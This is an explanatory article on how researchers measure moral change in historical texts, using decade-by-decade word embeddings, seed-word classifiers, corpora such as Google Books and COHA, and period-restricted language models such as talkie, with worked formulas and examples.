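# Historical moral change in texts and in language models trained on a single period

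## What counts as moral change in a body of text?

Historians have long studied how moral attitudes differ between periods by reading what people wrote. Since about 2010, researchers have also measured these differences by computer, in two ways. Some track which words appear near each other in books and newspapers, decade by decade. Others train a language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, only on text from before a chosen date, and then question it. Both use a corpus, a large collection of dated texts, and treat a period's writing as evidence of what people then thought was right or wrong.

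In *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020) placed the word "slavery" on a scale between words for virtue and words for vice in each decade from 1800 to the end of the twentieth century. In English-language books at the start of that period, the word lay near the border between virtue and vice. It then drifted toward the centre of the vice words, with a drop around the 1860s, the decade of the American Civil War.

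That looks like the history of a public turning against slavery, and Xie and colleagues read it that way, calling what they measure the moral sentiment of the public. But their data are books. To draw conclusions about the public, a researcher has to infer what authors believed from what they printed, and then what everybody else believed from what authors believed. A researcher may want to know about the printed record, the writers or the whole population, and a curve that answers the question for the printed record may be very weak evidence about the population.

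### Print, writers and population

A computer can count only what reached print. Michel, Shen and colleagues (2011), in *Quantitative analysis of culture using millions of digitized books*, found "slavery" 21,460 times in the books of 1861 that they had scanned, on 11,687 pages of 1,208 books, or about 55 times per million words. The frequency peaked in the early 1860s and again during the civil rights movement of 1955 to 1968. These figures are reliable as facts about print, but they don't show whether writers approved of slavery, because a planter's defence of it, an abolitionist's attack on it and a history of Rome all add to the count. The word's position on a scale from virtue to vice is more informative because it depends on the surrounding words, but it is still an average over everyone who published in a given decade.

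Even the printed record can shift only because authors changed their vocabulary. Michel and colleagues point out that "The Great War" fell out of use after 1941 because people had started to write "World War I".

It is harder to determine what writers believed, because people keep some of their views out of print and sometimes print things they do not believe. Censorship provides the clearest examples. Marc Chagall, the Jewish painter, is mentioned by his full name only once in the German books that Michel and colleagues searched for the years 1936 to 1944, while his fame kept growing in English books. His name appears nearly a hundred times in the German books from 1946 to 1954. The Nazi state had blacklisted artists and authors, so the gap is poor evidence that German writers had lost interest in Chagall. Over the same period, the names of banned political writers became 60% less frequent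 in German books, while those of Nazi party members rose by 500%. Milder pressures, such as a cautious publisher or a respectable readership, presumably have similar effects that are harder to detect.

A sincere writer may also fail to practise what he professes. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) studied how people today picture the morals of the past. In *Time Machine Experiments*, they asked separately how much people of a given time valued being kind and honest and how well they lived up to those values. Printed text is mainly evidence of what people valued. If an author in 1800 praised liberty but owned slaves, the corpus would record only the praise.

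Published text also doesn't represent the whole population. In 1800 most people wrote no books, and people who lived in slavery published almost nothing about it. Michel and colleagues concede that many voices are lost beyond recovery. *Exploring the Possibility of Peak Individualism, Humanity's Existential Crisis*, a study of word frequencies over two centuries, suggests that printed text should become more representative as literacy spreads and publishing gets cheaper. That seems right, but it complicates comparisons between 1800 and 1990. If a broader group of people was writing in 1990, some of the difference between the two dates comes from who was writing, and would be there even if nobody had ever changed their mind.

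Opinion surveys can help check whether the moral views in print match those of the population, and Xie and colleagues do this for recent times. They compared scores from books of the 1990s with a 2013 survey in which the Pew Research Center asked people in 40 countries whether things such as abortion were acceptable, unacceptable or not a moral issue. The scores and the answers visibly agreed, though over only eight topics. No such survey exists for 1800, so the beginning of the slavery curve remains unchecked, and the comparison covers only the end, where hardly anyone doubted the result.

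### Change and progress

Suppose both inferences succeed, and the population of 1990 did condemn slavery more than the population of 1800. That is a moral change, which is a difference over time in what people hold right or wrong. Moral progress is a moral change for the better. Calling the turn against slavery progress therefore requires a further premise, that slavery is wrong, and no corpus can supply it. A society that came to embrace slavery would have produced the same curve upside down, and we could not tell from the calculations alone which curve was better.

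With slavery, the premise is easy to overlook because practically every reader today accepts it. It is easier to notice with other words. When Xie and colleagues ranked common nouns by how fast they had moved toward the vice end of the scale, "propaganda" and "humiliation" came near the top, but so did "cheerfulness", "candour" and "exertion". If the English-speaking world did stop treating cheerfulness as a virtue, it may have lost something, but showing that would take an argument that the ranking doesn't provide.

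In *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals and the environment*, Leach, Kitchin and Sutton (2023) explicitly interpret the change they measure as progress. They found that words such as "care" and "compassion" became more strongly associated with words for people, animals and the natural world between the 1830s and the 1990s. They acknowledge that philosophers disagree about what moral progress is, but adopt the widespread view that it consists in the growth of the "moral circle", the range of beings whose welfare people care about. On that view, they write, their results can "support optimistic views of history".

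The study's conclusion depends heavily on its definition of moral progress. Someone who thinks that a wider moral circle can come at the expense of duties to one's own family, or that people can easily use kind words without acting kindly, could accept every number in the study and be no more optimistic. The conclusion also relies on inferring beliefs from language. Leach and colleagues call this inference tentative because word associations don't closely match survey responses over time, and nobody fully understands why they match at all. Measurements of text alone therefore cannot establish moral progress, though they can establish moral change, at least in print.

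### The dated corpora

Most of the studies draw on the same few collections. The largest is Google Books, which Google scanned mainly from more than 40 university libraries. The version that Michel and colleagues described held 5.2 million books, about 4% of all books ever printed, with 361 billion words of English. A later version holds about eight million books. Copyright prevents the release of the texts, so researchers get yearly counts of n-grams, or runs of n words. For example, "slavery" is a 1-gram and "stock market" is a 2-gram. Google keeps only n-grams that occur in at least 40 books, and leaves out badly scanned books and all serials, including newspapers and magazines.

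The collection is also very uneven over time, with about 60 million words for 1800, 1.4 billion for 1900 and 8 billion for 2000, so any statement about the early decades rests on a small fraction of the text. *Characterizing the Google Books Corpus* also warns against assuming that the scanned books are an unbiased sample of what people published.

The Corpus of Historical American English (COHA) is about a thousandth of the size and much more carefully put together. According to its official description, *Composition of the Corpus of Historical American English*, it contains 475 million words from the 1820s to the 2010s. Its compilers kept the mix of genres steady, so that a change in the use of a word is less likely to come from something like an increase in scientific books. Fiction, together with film and television scripts from the 1930s on, makes up a little over half of the words in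 every decade but the 1920s. This is a problem for the study of morals, since a villain's speech in a novel counts for as much as a sermon of the same length. The corpus has no newspapers from before the 1860s. The compilers dropped the 1810s in 2021 because that decade had only about a million words, poorly balanced across genres. Older studies that start in the 1810s used an earlier edition.

Newspaper archives fill part of the gap that Google Books leaves. The main public-domain collection for the United States is the Library of Congress's Chronicling America. Its page scans are hard to analyse directly, so *American Stories* (2023) converts them into a dataset of 1.14 billion content regions that lets researchers work with whole articles. Local papers record the daily life of small communities in a way that books seldom do, although editors and advertisers don't represent the whole population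 either.

### Word vectors and the list of moral words

Researchers use word embeddings to study whether authors approved of the thing a word names, which word counts cannot show. A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that stands for a word, and a program learns it from the words that occur nearby. In the procedure Leach and colleagues describe, every word starts with random numbers. The program goes through the corpus, tries to predict each word from its neighbours, and adjusts the numbers whenever it predicts badly. Words with similar neighbours, such as "fork" and "knife", end up with vectors that point in similar directions, unlike those of "fork" and "sky". If a corpus has many sentences in which dad is at the office and mom is in the kitchen, "dad" will end up closer to "office" than "mom" does, even if no author states the stereotype. Researchers can follow a word like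 "slavery" through time by training on each decade separately, which gives one set of vectors per decade, called diachronic embeddings.

Following it toward vice requires some way of fixing where vice is. Researchers do this with seed words, a chosen list that defines the scale, and they compare the vector of "slavery" with the vectors on the list. Many of the lists come from moral foundations theory. This is a theory in social psychology, associated above all with Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham, which tries to explain how moral judgement varies between cultures by tracing it to five "foundations". Each has a good and a bad pole:

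- care and harm
- fairness and cheating
- loyalty and betrayal
- authority and subversion
- sanctity and degradation

In 2009 Graham, Haidt and Brian Nosek published the Moral Foundations Dictionary, which assigns words to these ten poles. Xie and colleagues pool its words into one good group and one bad group to decide whether a period's writers treated something as right or wrong, and they use the ten poles separately to determine what kind of right or wrong it was. To decide whether a word had any moral meaning at all, they add a set of words that people rate as neither pleasant nor unpleasant. "Democracy" is an example of a word whose kind of moral meaning changed. It leaned toward the bad side in books of the early nineteenth century, where Xie and colleagues connect it with subversion, and by the end of the twentieth it had become associated with fairness.

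Psychologists chose the dictionary's words in the 2000s, and a list drawn up in 1800 might have given far more room to honour, piety and chastity. Even so, the modern words group together well in old books. Xie and colleagues removed one seed word at a time and used the remaining words to classify it as a virtue or a vice. The classification was right in about 89% of cases, averaged over all the decades from 1800. So the modern virtue words were already associated with each other two centuries ago, but this test can't show whether they were the words that mattered most to people then.

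Leach and colleagues compiled their own list, with words such as "sympathy" at one end and "apathy" at the other. When they repeated the analysis with words for the care foundation, they got the same upward trend.

### Models that continue text and models that answer

A base model is a language model that has learned only to predict how a text continues. Given the first line of a newspaper column, it writes more of the column. To make it answer questions and follow instructions, developers train it further on examples of good answers or on ratings of its own answers. This stage is called post-training.

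*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a period-restricted model, meaning one whose training text stops at a cutoff date, in this case the end of 1930. Talkie has a base version and a conversational version. The base version learned from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. For the conversational version, its makers began with pairs of instructions and responses drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares talkie with other models whose cutoffs go back as far as 1875, several of which also exist in both versions.

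For moral questions, it matters a good deal whether one asks a base model or a post-trained one. A base model's continuation is a sample of what might have appeared in print, so it is close to the printed record but is weak evidence of any one writer's convictions. A post-trained model replies in a single voice that sounds like somebody's opinion, and part of that opinion may come from the post-training. Talkie's makers used a present-day model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to grade how well talkie followed instructions, and they admit that this shaped its behaviour in ways foreign to 1930. Yakura and colleagues, who ran their study with talkie, say that talking to such a model does not establish what people of the period believed.

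Moral change matters to people who work on AI because language models learn from human writing, and in every past era some of that writing defended practices that most people now condemn. A model trained on such writing learns those defences along with the grammar. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained only on Polish text from before 1918. When its developers gave a small one the period phrase for "the Jewish question in Galicia", it continued with a newspaper column about a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, a stock figure of the antisemitic press. The prompt had named the topic, and a larger model in the same family, given a neutral opening about news from Warsaw, produced a birth notice. Still, the small model had learned the prejudice from its ordinary training text. The models now in general use learned mostly from present-day writing, and their developers cannot easily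 tell which parts of it later generations will condemn.

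## How do word vectors from each decade yield a moral score?

To produce a curve like the one for "slavery", researchers split a corpus into decades and train a separate set of word vectors on each. They may then have to align the sets so that a position means the same thing in every decade. Next they choose seed words for right and wrong, compute a score for "slavery" in each decade, and plot the scores over time.

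### Splitting the corpus and training the vectors

Xie and colleagues, like many others, follow the procedure set out in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change* (Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky, 2016). Hamilton and colleagues divided Google Books and COHA into decades. They left the 2000s out of the Google Books data because Google had changed how it sampled books, which left 20 decades of Google Books, from 1800 to 1999.

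Dividing texts by decade is a compromise, because shorter periods would date a change more precisely but contain less text. A vector based on a handful of sentences is mostly noise, so Hamilton and colleagues dropped any word that occurred fewer than 500 times in a period of Google Books, or fewer than 100 times in COHA. Researchers with more or less text choose other periods. *DUKweb* (2021), a collection of vectors from archived British websites, has one set per year, while *Dynamics of Meaning* (2026), a study of the Sri Lankan language Sinhala, compares whole centuries.

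Xie and colleagues use vectors from a training method called skip-gram. It reverses the task that Leach and colleagues describe, since the program predicts the neighbours from the word and not the word from its neighbours. *Speciesism in everyday language* offers the example "please put the knife on the table". Hamilton and colleagues count four words on each side as neighbours, so "knife" has all the other words of this phrase as its neighbours. The program keeps two vectors for every word, one for when the word is in the middle and one for when it is a neighbour. It takes the middle vector of "knife" and the neighbour vector of "table", multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results, which gives the dot product of the two vectors. It then adjusts both vectors slightly so that the dot product rises. It also draws some words at random, such as "senate", and adjusts the vectors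 so that their dot product with "knife" falls. After many such adjustments, the vectors approximately satisfy

$$p(c \mid w) \propto \exp(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{c})$$

where $p(c \mid w)$ is the probability of finding the neighbour $c$ near the word $w$. Each vector has 300 numbers, and *Mechanisms upholding the persistence of stigma across 100 years of historical text*, a study that uses the same two corpora, describes 300 numbers and a window of four words as standard settings.

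To test whether such vectors capture real changes, Hamilton and colleagues collected 28 shifts in meaning that dictionaries and earlier research had documented, such as the movement of "gay" away from "happy" and toward "homosexual". In the full Google Books corpus, the skip-gram vectors moved in the right direction every time, and the trend was statistically significant in 89% of cases. In COHA, which is far smaller, they moved in the right direction in 87.5% of cases, and only half of the trends were significant. So if a curve from COHA shows no significant trend, the corpus may be too small to reveal one.

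Hamilton and colleagues published their finished vectors. Xie and colleagues used them for their moral curves, and *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2018) used them for most of its historical work on stereotypes in the United States. A fault in the shared vectors would affect both studies, so they provide little check on each other at this step.

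### Two ways to measure closeness

Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between two points. For vectors $u$ and $v$, one subtracts each number in $v$ from the matching number in $u$, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root:

$$\lVert u - v \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_i (u_i - v_i)^2}$$

Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between the vectors:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

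Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors (1, 1) and (3, 3) have a cosine similarity of 1, although they are 2.83 apart.

Many researchers, including Garg and colleagues, first scale every vector to length 1. The squared Euclidean distance between two vectors u and v is then 2 − 2 cos(u, v), so word pairs with higher cosine similarity always have smaller distances, and the choice between the two measures hardly matters.

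### Lining up the decades

Vectors from two separate training runs can't be compared directly. Applying the same rotation to all the vectors from one run, both the middle vectors and the neighbour vectors, would leave every dot product unchanged, so the rotated vectors would predict the text exactly as well as the originals. Training therefore favours no particular orientation, and the random starting numbers determine which one results. Kulkarni, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2014) point out in *Statistically Significant Detection of Linguistic Change* that two runs on exactly the same text could give every word the same nearest neighbours but different coordinates.

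Hamilton and colleagues correct for this by orthogonal Procrustes alignment. Procrustes was a robber in Greek myth who stretched his guests or cut them down to fit a bed, though the orthogonal version does neither and only turns the vectors. Let $W^{(t)}$ be the table of all word vectors for decade $t$, with one column per word. The best turn is

$$R^{(t)} = \arg\min_{Q^\top Q = I} \lVert Q W^{(t)} - W^{(t+1)} \rVert_F$$

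$Q$ is a matrix, a square table of numbers that applies the same transformation to every vector. The condition $Q^\top Q = I$ restricts it to rotations and reflections, which leave all lengths and angles unchanged. The double bars with the $F$ denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the difference. $R^{(t)}$ is therefore the rotation or reflection that brings the word vectors of one decade as close as possible, overall, to those of the same words in the next.

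No trial and error is necessary, because the problem has an exact solution. One multiplies $W^{(t+1)}$ by the transpose of $W^{(t)}$ and applies singular value decomposition, a standard way of writing any matrix as a turn, a stretch and another turn:

$$W^{(t+1)} W^{(t)\top} = U \Sigma V^\top$$

The solution is $R^{(t)} = U V^\top$, which keeps the two turns and leaves out the stretch $\Sigma$. The squared distance depends on $Q$ only through the sum of the dot products between each turned vector and its counterpart in the next decade. A larger sum means a smaller distance, and $U V^\top$ makes the sum as large as possible.

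A transformation that could also stretch the vectors would fit more closely, but it would change the distances between words of the same decade, which the researcher wants to study. *Subdiffusive semantic evolution in Indo-European languages* (2022) proves that a linear transformation must be orthogonal to keep the total size of the cloud of words constant.

The alignment assumes that most words kept roughly the same meaning, as Kulkarni and colleagues state. If a large part of the vocabulary shifted together in a way that resembled a rotation, the alignment would remove some of that shift along with the accidental difference. Researchers can reduce this risk by fitting the rotation to selected words. *Dynamics of Meaning* uses 210 anchor words, then measures the difference that remains after the rotation, which indicates how well the periods fit together.

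Some training methods make a later rotation unnecessary. One starts each decade's training from the finished vectors of the decade before, so the orientation carries over. Another, the "compass" method, trains one set of vectors on all periods together, freezes it, and trains each period against it. *QMUL-SDS @ DIACR-Ita* (2020) tests the compass method on Italian and compares the vectors of two periods directly. Still, *Simple, Interpretable and Stable Method for Detecting Words with Usage Change* (2021) describes Procrustes alignment followed by cosine distance as the predominant approach. *DUKweb* uses this approach partly because training the years in sequence would take longer and there is no clear evidence that it would produce better vectors.

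### From seed words to a probability

None of the 300 numbers in a vector has a meaning by itself, so researchers need seed words to find moral directions among them. According to *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024), the Moral Foundations Dictionary contains 324 words, or about 32 for each of its ten poles. Xie and colleagues average the vectors of the seed words in each class. The average is called the centroid, and they classify a word by how near it lies to each centroid:

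$$p(c \mid q) = \frac{\exp(-\lVert q - \bar{s}_c \rVert)}{\sum_k \exp(-\lVert q - \bar{s}_k \rVert)}$$

Here $q$ is the word's vector, $\bar{s}_c$ is the centroid of class $c$, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the classes. The distance is Euclidean and not squared. The formula is a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into probabilities by making them all positive and making them add up to 1. The class with the nearest centroid gets the highest probability. The formula has no settings to adjust, which is one reason Xie and colleagues preferred it to the alternatives they tested.

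They apply the formula at three levels:

1. Moral relevance has two classes, the moral seed words and an equal number of neutral words.
2. Moral polarity has two classes, virtue and vice.
3. The moral foundations have ten classes, one for each pole.

For a two-word topic, they average the vectors of the two words and treat the result as a single word.

Each level uses its own centroids, so results at different levels don't have to agree. A word can move toward vice and still be on the side of virtue. "Cheerfulness", for instance, was among the nouns that moved fastest toward vice over two hundred years, but in the twentieth century it still fitted the good pole of sanctity best out of the ten foundation poles.

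### A worked example

To simplify the calculation, this example uses invented numbers and two dimensions instead of 300. The centroid of the virtue words is at (1, 0) and that of the vice words is at (−1, 0). A word lies at (0.2, 0.5) in an early decade and at (−0.6, 0.3) in a late decade.

In the early decade, the word's distance from virtue is √(0.8² + 0.5²) = 0.94, and its distance from vice is √(1.2² + 0.5²) = 1.30. The exponentials of the negative distances are 0.389 and 0.273. Dividing the first by the sum of both gives a probability of 0.59 that the word belongs with virtue. The same steps for the late decade give 0.24.

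| | Early decade | Late decade |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the word | (0.2, 0.5) | (−0.6, 0.3) |
| Distance from virtue | 0.94 | 1.63 |
| Distance from vice | 1.30 | 0.50 |
| Probability of virtue | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Log odds of virtue | 0.36 | −1.13 |

The last row gives the log odds, which Xie and colleagues plot for relevance and polarity. The log odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of virtue to the probability of vice. With this classifier, they equal the distance from vice minus the distance from virtue, so zero means that the word is equally far from both.

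The probability of 0.24 is a distance expressed on a different scale. It doesn't mean that 24% of writers approved of the thing, or that a reader had a 24% chance of finding it praised. Even a word exactly on the virtue centroid would get only 0.88, because the log odds can't exceed the distance between the two centroids, which is 2 in this example.

With real vectors the range can be much narrower. In their supplement, Xie and colleagues plot the scores of "gay" on an axis that runs only from about −0.05 to 0.05 in log odds, or probabilities between 0.49 and 0.51. Differences this small could easily be noise in any single decade, so a steady trend over many decades is better evidence than the score in any one of them.

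*Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* describes another common score, which measures how closely a word's vector aligns with the direction from bad words to good words. In the example, the cosine similarity between the word's vector and the direction from vice to virtue falls from 0.37 to −0.89. The softmax gives different numbers, but they also show the word moving toward vice.

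### When the rotation makes no difference

In the example the centroids stayed where they were. In real text the seed words move as well, and Xie and colleagues compute the scores for each decade from that decade's own vectors. The word and the centroids then come from the same training run, and the rotation becomes unnecessary. Turning the whole set moves the word and the centroids together, so every distance between them remains the same:

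$$\lVert Qq - Q\bar{s}_c \rVert = \lVert q - \bar{s}_c \rVert$$

Hamilton and colleagues make the same point about the cosine similarity of two words within one period. Xie and colleagues used aligned vectors, but would have gotten the same probabilities without alignment.

Scoring a word against another decade's centroids can reverse the apparent direction of change. Suppose the training run for the late decade came out rotated by half a circle. The word would lie at (0.6, −0.3), with virtue at (−1, 0) and vice at (1, 0). It would still score 0.24 against the centroids of its own decade, but it would score 0.76 against those of the early decade. A word that had moved toward vice would then seem to have moved toward virtue.

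The rotation is therefore necessary whenever a calculation combines vectors from different runs. Examples include scoring every decade on a moral scale fixed in one decade, and measuring how far a word has moved by comparing its vectors from two dates. Xie and colleagues need aligned vectors to plot the path of "slavery" across two centuries in a single figure. *Characterizing Linguistic Shifts in Croatian News via Diachronic Word Embeddings* (2025) reports another case, in which a sentiment model trained on vectors from one period was applied to vectors from another. Alignment is also necessary to average several runs from a single period and so reduce noise, as *Subdiffusive semantic evolution in Indo-European languages* does with 80 runs for each period.

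Even within a decade, some classifiers depend on how the vectors are oriented. Naive Bayes, one of the alternatives that Xie and colleagues tested, measures the spread of each class's seed words along each of the 300 axes separately. Rotating the vectors changes those spreads and therefore the probabilities. The centroid classifier doesn't have this problem because it uses only distances.

Recomputing the centroids for each decade also has a drawback. If "slavery" comes closer to the vice words, the score alone doesn't show whether "slavery" or the vice words moved.

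### From scores to a trend

The simplest way to summarize how a word's moral score changed is to fit a straight line to its scores from each decade. Xie and colleagues did this for the 10,000 most frequent nouns in Google Books, using the slope of the line through each noun's 20 scores as its rate of moral change. They then removed nouns whose relevance score averaged below 0.5, since a change in polarity means little for a word with no moral content. "Propaganda" had the steepest slope in their published lists, falling 0.00775 per decade, or about 0.15 over the whole period.

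A straight line describes gradual drift better than a sudden break. If a word's score held steady for a century, dropped in the 1860s and then held steady again, the slope would spread that drop over all 20 decades. To track the similarity of two words, Hamilton and colleagues use a rank correlation, which shows only whether later decades tend to have higher or lower values than earlier ones. It works for a curve of any shape that mostly goes one way, but it doesn't measure the size of the change. So it helps to look at the plotted points as well as either summary.

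### How well the classifier recovers known moral words

Xie and colleagues ran their test, in which they classify each seed word from the remaining ones, at all three levels. For the centroid classifier, the share of correct answers was as follows:

| Vectors | Relevance | Polarity | Ten foundation poles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Books, 1990s | 84% | 90% | 59% |
| COHA, 1990s | 78% | 80% | 40% |
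| Google Books, average over 1800–1999 | 82% | 89% | 64% |
| Guessing at random | 50% | 50% | 10% |

Classification is about as accurate on old text as on modern text. It also varies little between decades, with a standard deviation of only one or two percentage points across the 20 decades. Accuracy on the foundations is even slightly higher over the whole period than in the 1990s, possibly because the rarer seed words had no vectors in the early decades, which would have left an easier set to classify. Xie and colleagues ran the historical test only on Google Books because COHA's earliest decades had no vectors at all for some of the ten categories.

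The size of the corpus affects the classifier's accuracy more than the age of the corpus does. With COHA, the classifier confuses virtue and vice for a fifth of the seed words and identifies the right foundation less than half the time. Claims that a word moved from one foundation to another are therefore much less reliable than claims that it moved toward virtue or vice, even with Google Books, where roughly four in ten foundation assignments are wrong.

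The choice of classifier matters less. A vote among the five nearest seed words reached 93% accuracy on polarity in the Google Books vectors for the 1990s, against 90% for the centroids, but it did worse with COHA. Xie and colleagues kept the centroids because they were simple and nearly as accurate.

These percentages probably overstate the method's accuracy, because the test words come from a dictionary of plainly moral words, while the words that interest historians, such as "slavery" or "wage", are harder to classify. In a second test with far more words, Xie and colleagues compared their polarity scores with people's ratings of how pleasant or unpleasant words were. The correlation was 0.43 over 12,293 words with Google Books and 0.38 over 7,141 words with COHA. Even at the higher correlation, the two sets of scores share only about 18% of their variation. The match couldn't be perfect,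 since "dessert" is pleasant without being virtuous, as Xie and colleagues note. Still, with this much unexplained variation, the scores are more trustworthy for a general pattern over many words than for any single word. The ratings are also modern, so the test can't be repeated for 1800.

### The same arithmetic for stereotypes

Garg and colleagues use almost the same calculation to measure stereotypes, with groups of people in place of virtue and vice. They average the vectors of words for men, such as "he" and "father", and of words for women, such as "she" and "mother". They then take a list of neutral words, for instance occupations, and leave out any that name a gender outright, such as "fireman". Their score, the relative norm distance, is

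$$\sum_{v_m \in M} \left( \lVert v_m - v_1 \rVert - \lVert v_m - v_2 \rVert \right)$$

where $M$ is the list of neutral words, $v_1$ is the average vector of group one and $v_2$ that of group two. A positive score means that the neutral words lie closer to group two. With men as group one and women as group two, a positive score for occupations would mean that they lean toward women. (In the opening summary of the paper, Garg and colleagues describe the sign the other way round, but their graphs agree with the formula.)

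For a single neutral word, this is the same subtraction that produces the log odds in the moral classifier. With the vice words as group one and the virtue words as group two, the score of the word in the worked example would again fall from 0.36 to −1.13.

Because the formula adds up the scores of all the words in a list, opposite stereotypes can cancel out. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the average for men is at (1, 0), the average for women at (0, 1), "engineer" at (0.8, 0.6) and "nurse" at (0.6, 0.8). "Engineer" scores −0.26 and "nurse" scores +0.26, so the list scores zero even though each occupation is stereotyped. Garg and colleagues therefore also examine occupations one by one and compare the scores with census figures on who did each job.

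A relative score also does not change if a word such as "engineer" moves closer to the words for women and to the words for men by the same amount.

The choice of distance measure makes little difference here. In an appendix to the paper's 2017 preprint, Garg and colleagues repeated the calculation with cosine similarity for eight combinations of vectors, word lists and groups. The correlations between the two versions ranged from 0.973 to 0.999, as expected for vectors of length 1.

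The choice of group words matters more. Garg and colleagues represent each ethnic group with 20 surnames, such as "Chen" and "Wong" for Asian Americans, because common surnames in the United States differ a good deal between most ethnic groups. But Black and white Americans share so many surnames that their lists were almost identical, so Garg and colleagues had to leave Black Americans out of the analysis.

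## What has changed in the moral language of the past two centuries?

Researchers have found clear changes in how English-language books treat particular things. For example, "slavery" became more closely associated with words for vice, and "democracy" with words for virtue. Openly moral words such as "evil" also became rarer until about 1980 and then more common again. Researchers disagree about whether writers came to show moral concern for a wider range of people and other beings. Two studies of Google Books suggest opposite answers. A likely reason is that one measured which words occur together, while the other counted words.

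### Slavery, democracy and other single concepts

Historians already know roughly how attitudes to slavery and democracy developed, so both make good test cases for the moral classifier. Xie and colleagues connect the rise of "democracy" with the spread of democratic government in Western countries. The method can recover a known trend, but their curves date it only roughly. Google Books mixes British and American authors, and Britain's Parliament voted in 1833 to abolish slavery in most of the empire, a generation before the American Civil War. The drop in the slavery curve around the 1860s may therefore come mostly from American books.

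The classifier places their third example, "gay", outside morality until modern times. The word came to mean homosexual only in the 1930s, so for most of the period its curve doesn't measure attitudes to homosexuality. Many Victorians condemned sex between men, but they used other words for it, and a researcher would have to track those words to study that attitude.

Changes of meaning also complicate Xie and colleagues' lists of the nouns that moved fastest. "Propaganda", which tops the list of nouns that moved toward vice, once referred mainly to the Catholic Church's missionary work, and the sense of dishonest mass persuasion spread in the twentieth century. People may have disapproved of dishonest persuasion just as much in 1800. Xie and colleagues had no independent record to check the lists against, so the lists are more useful to historians as a source of questions than as findings.

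Xie and colleagues studied 606 nouns that had changed from morally neutral to morally relevant, or the reverse, between the 1800s and the 1990s. They compared each noun's rate of change with its concreteness, a rating of how far a word names something that people can see or touch. Abstract nouns gained moral relevance faster than concrete ones. The relationship held after they controlled for word length and for frequency, which they needed to control for because Hamilton and colleagues had reported that rare words change their meaning faster than common ones. It disappeared when they shuffled the decades into a random order. The result concerns only relevance, so it doesn't show whether abstract things were more likely to gain or lose approval.

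A scale from virtue to vice also misses some moral changes. "Crime" will lie near the vice words in any century, yet people may change their minds about what criminals deserve. *AETAS* (Wang, 2025) instead uses a scale from mercy to retribution, and applies it to records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. Wang follows "justice", "crime", "poverty" and "insanity" and relates their movements to penal reform and to the debates over transportation, the shipping of convicts overseas. Wang also splits the text of each period in half and compares the vectors from the two halves. Because both halves come from the same period, the difference between them indicates how far a word must move before the movement counts as historical change.

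### From neighbouring words to what people have in mind

Word vectors record which words occur together, and using them to measure moral judgement requires a further assumption. "Cigarettes" might often occur near "law" and "regulation" before many people think that smoking is wrong. Yang Xu, who worked on the moral classifier with Xie, has since helped to develop HistMoral, a method that starts from people's own word associations. *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, by Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues, applies it to more than 20,000 concepts in COHA from the 1850s to the 2000s, and to 1.8 million New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007.

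HistMoral relies on a recent experiment in which people saw a word and gave the first words that came to mind. For "smoking", common answers include "unhealthy", "addiction" and "bad". The dataset has 100 answers for each of more than 12,000 words. If a word has $T$ answers, of which $M$ are moral terms, $P$ of them positive and $N$ negative, then

$$\text{relevance} = \frac{M}{T} \qquad \text{polarity} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{P - N}{2T}$$

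In an invented example, 20 of the 100 answers to "smoking" are moral terms, 4 positive and 16 negative. The word's relevance is 0.20 and its polarity is 0.44, which is slightly negative because 0.5 is neutral. The formula divides by all the answers, so a word's polarity is far from 0.5 only if most of its associations are moral terms that lean the same way.

Nobody ran such experiments in the 1850s, so Ramezani and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the experimental scores from COHA texts of the 2000s. For each word, the network received a map of the words that most often appear next to it and a vector from the language model BERT, averaged over all the sentences containing the word. They then gave the network texts from earlier decades and used its predictions to estimate what each word would have brought to mind at the time.

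The method assumes that the link between a word's surroundings and its moral associations was the same in 1850 as in 2000. BERT also learned from modern text, so its vectors for words in old sentences may partly reflect present-day meanings. Either problem would probably make the past look too much like the present in the curves.

For the 2000s, Ramezani and colleagues could test the predictions on words they had kept out of training. The correlation between the predictions and the experimental results was 0.67 for relevance and 0.68 for polarity, which leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. The researchers report that the other methods they tried were less accurate. When they averaged the relevance scores over 117 categories, such as fish, furniture and crime, the rank correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.57 for GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI.

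For earlier decades, the scores could only be checked against what history would suggest. The moral relevance of "axis" peaks sharply in the 1940s, when the word named Germany and its allies, and again in the 2000s, after President George W. Bush spoke of an "axis of evil". More generally, the names of countries and peoples had higher moral relevance and more negative polarity during war than in peacetime, and the losing side fared worse than the winning side. These differences were small, between 0.15 and 0.27 standard deviations. A statistical model that used the scores and the general tone of the text to tell winners from losers was right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

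Diseases show the clearest pattern. In COHA, words such as "cholera" and "smallpox" scored more than two standard deviations above random words in moral relevance, and the category as a whole gained relevance between the 1850s and the 2000s. Ramezani and colleagues interpret this as the moralization of disease, which other researchers have described. But moral foundations theory counts physical as well as spiritual contagion under sanctity and degradation, so a list of moral terms based on the theory will tend to make a disease look morally relevant even if nobody blames the patients. Words for supernatural beings, such as "god" and "devil", were also highly relevant, but became less so.

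Ramezani and colleagues also compared their scores with opinion survey data from the polling company Gallup. They report that the moral associations of concepts grew along with public concern about the related issues. This is a better check than the comparison with the Pew survey, which covered only a single year, because it tests whether the scores change when opinion changes. But the survey data don't go back to the nineteenth century, where the reconstruction most needs support.

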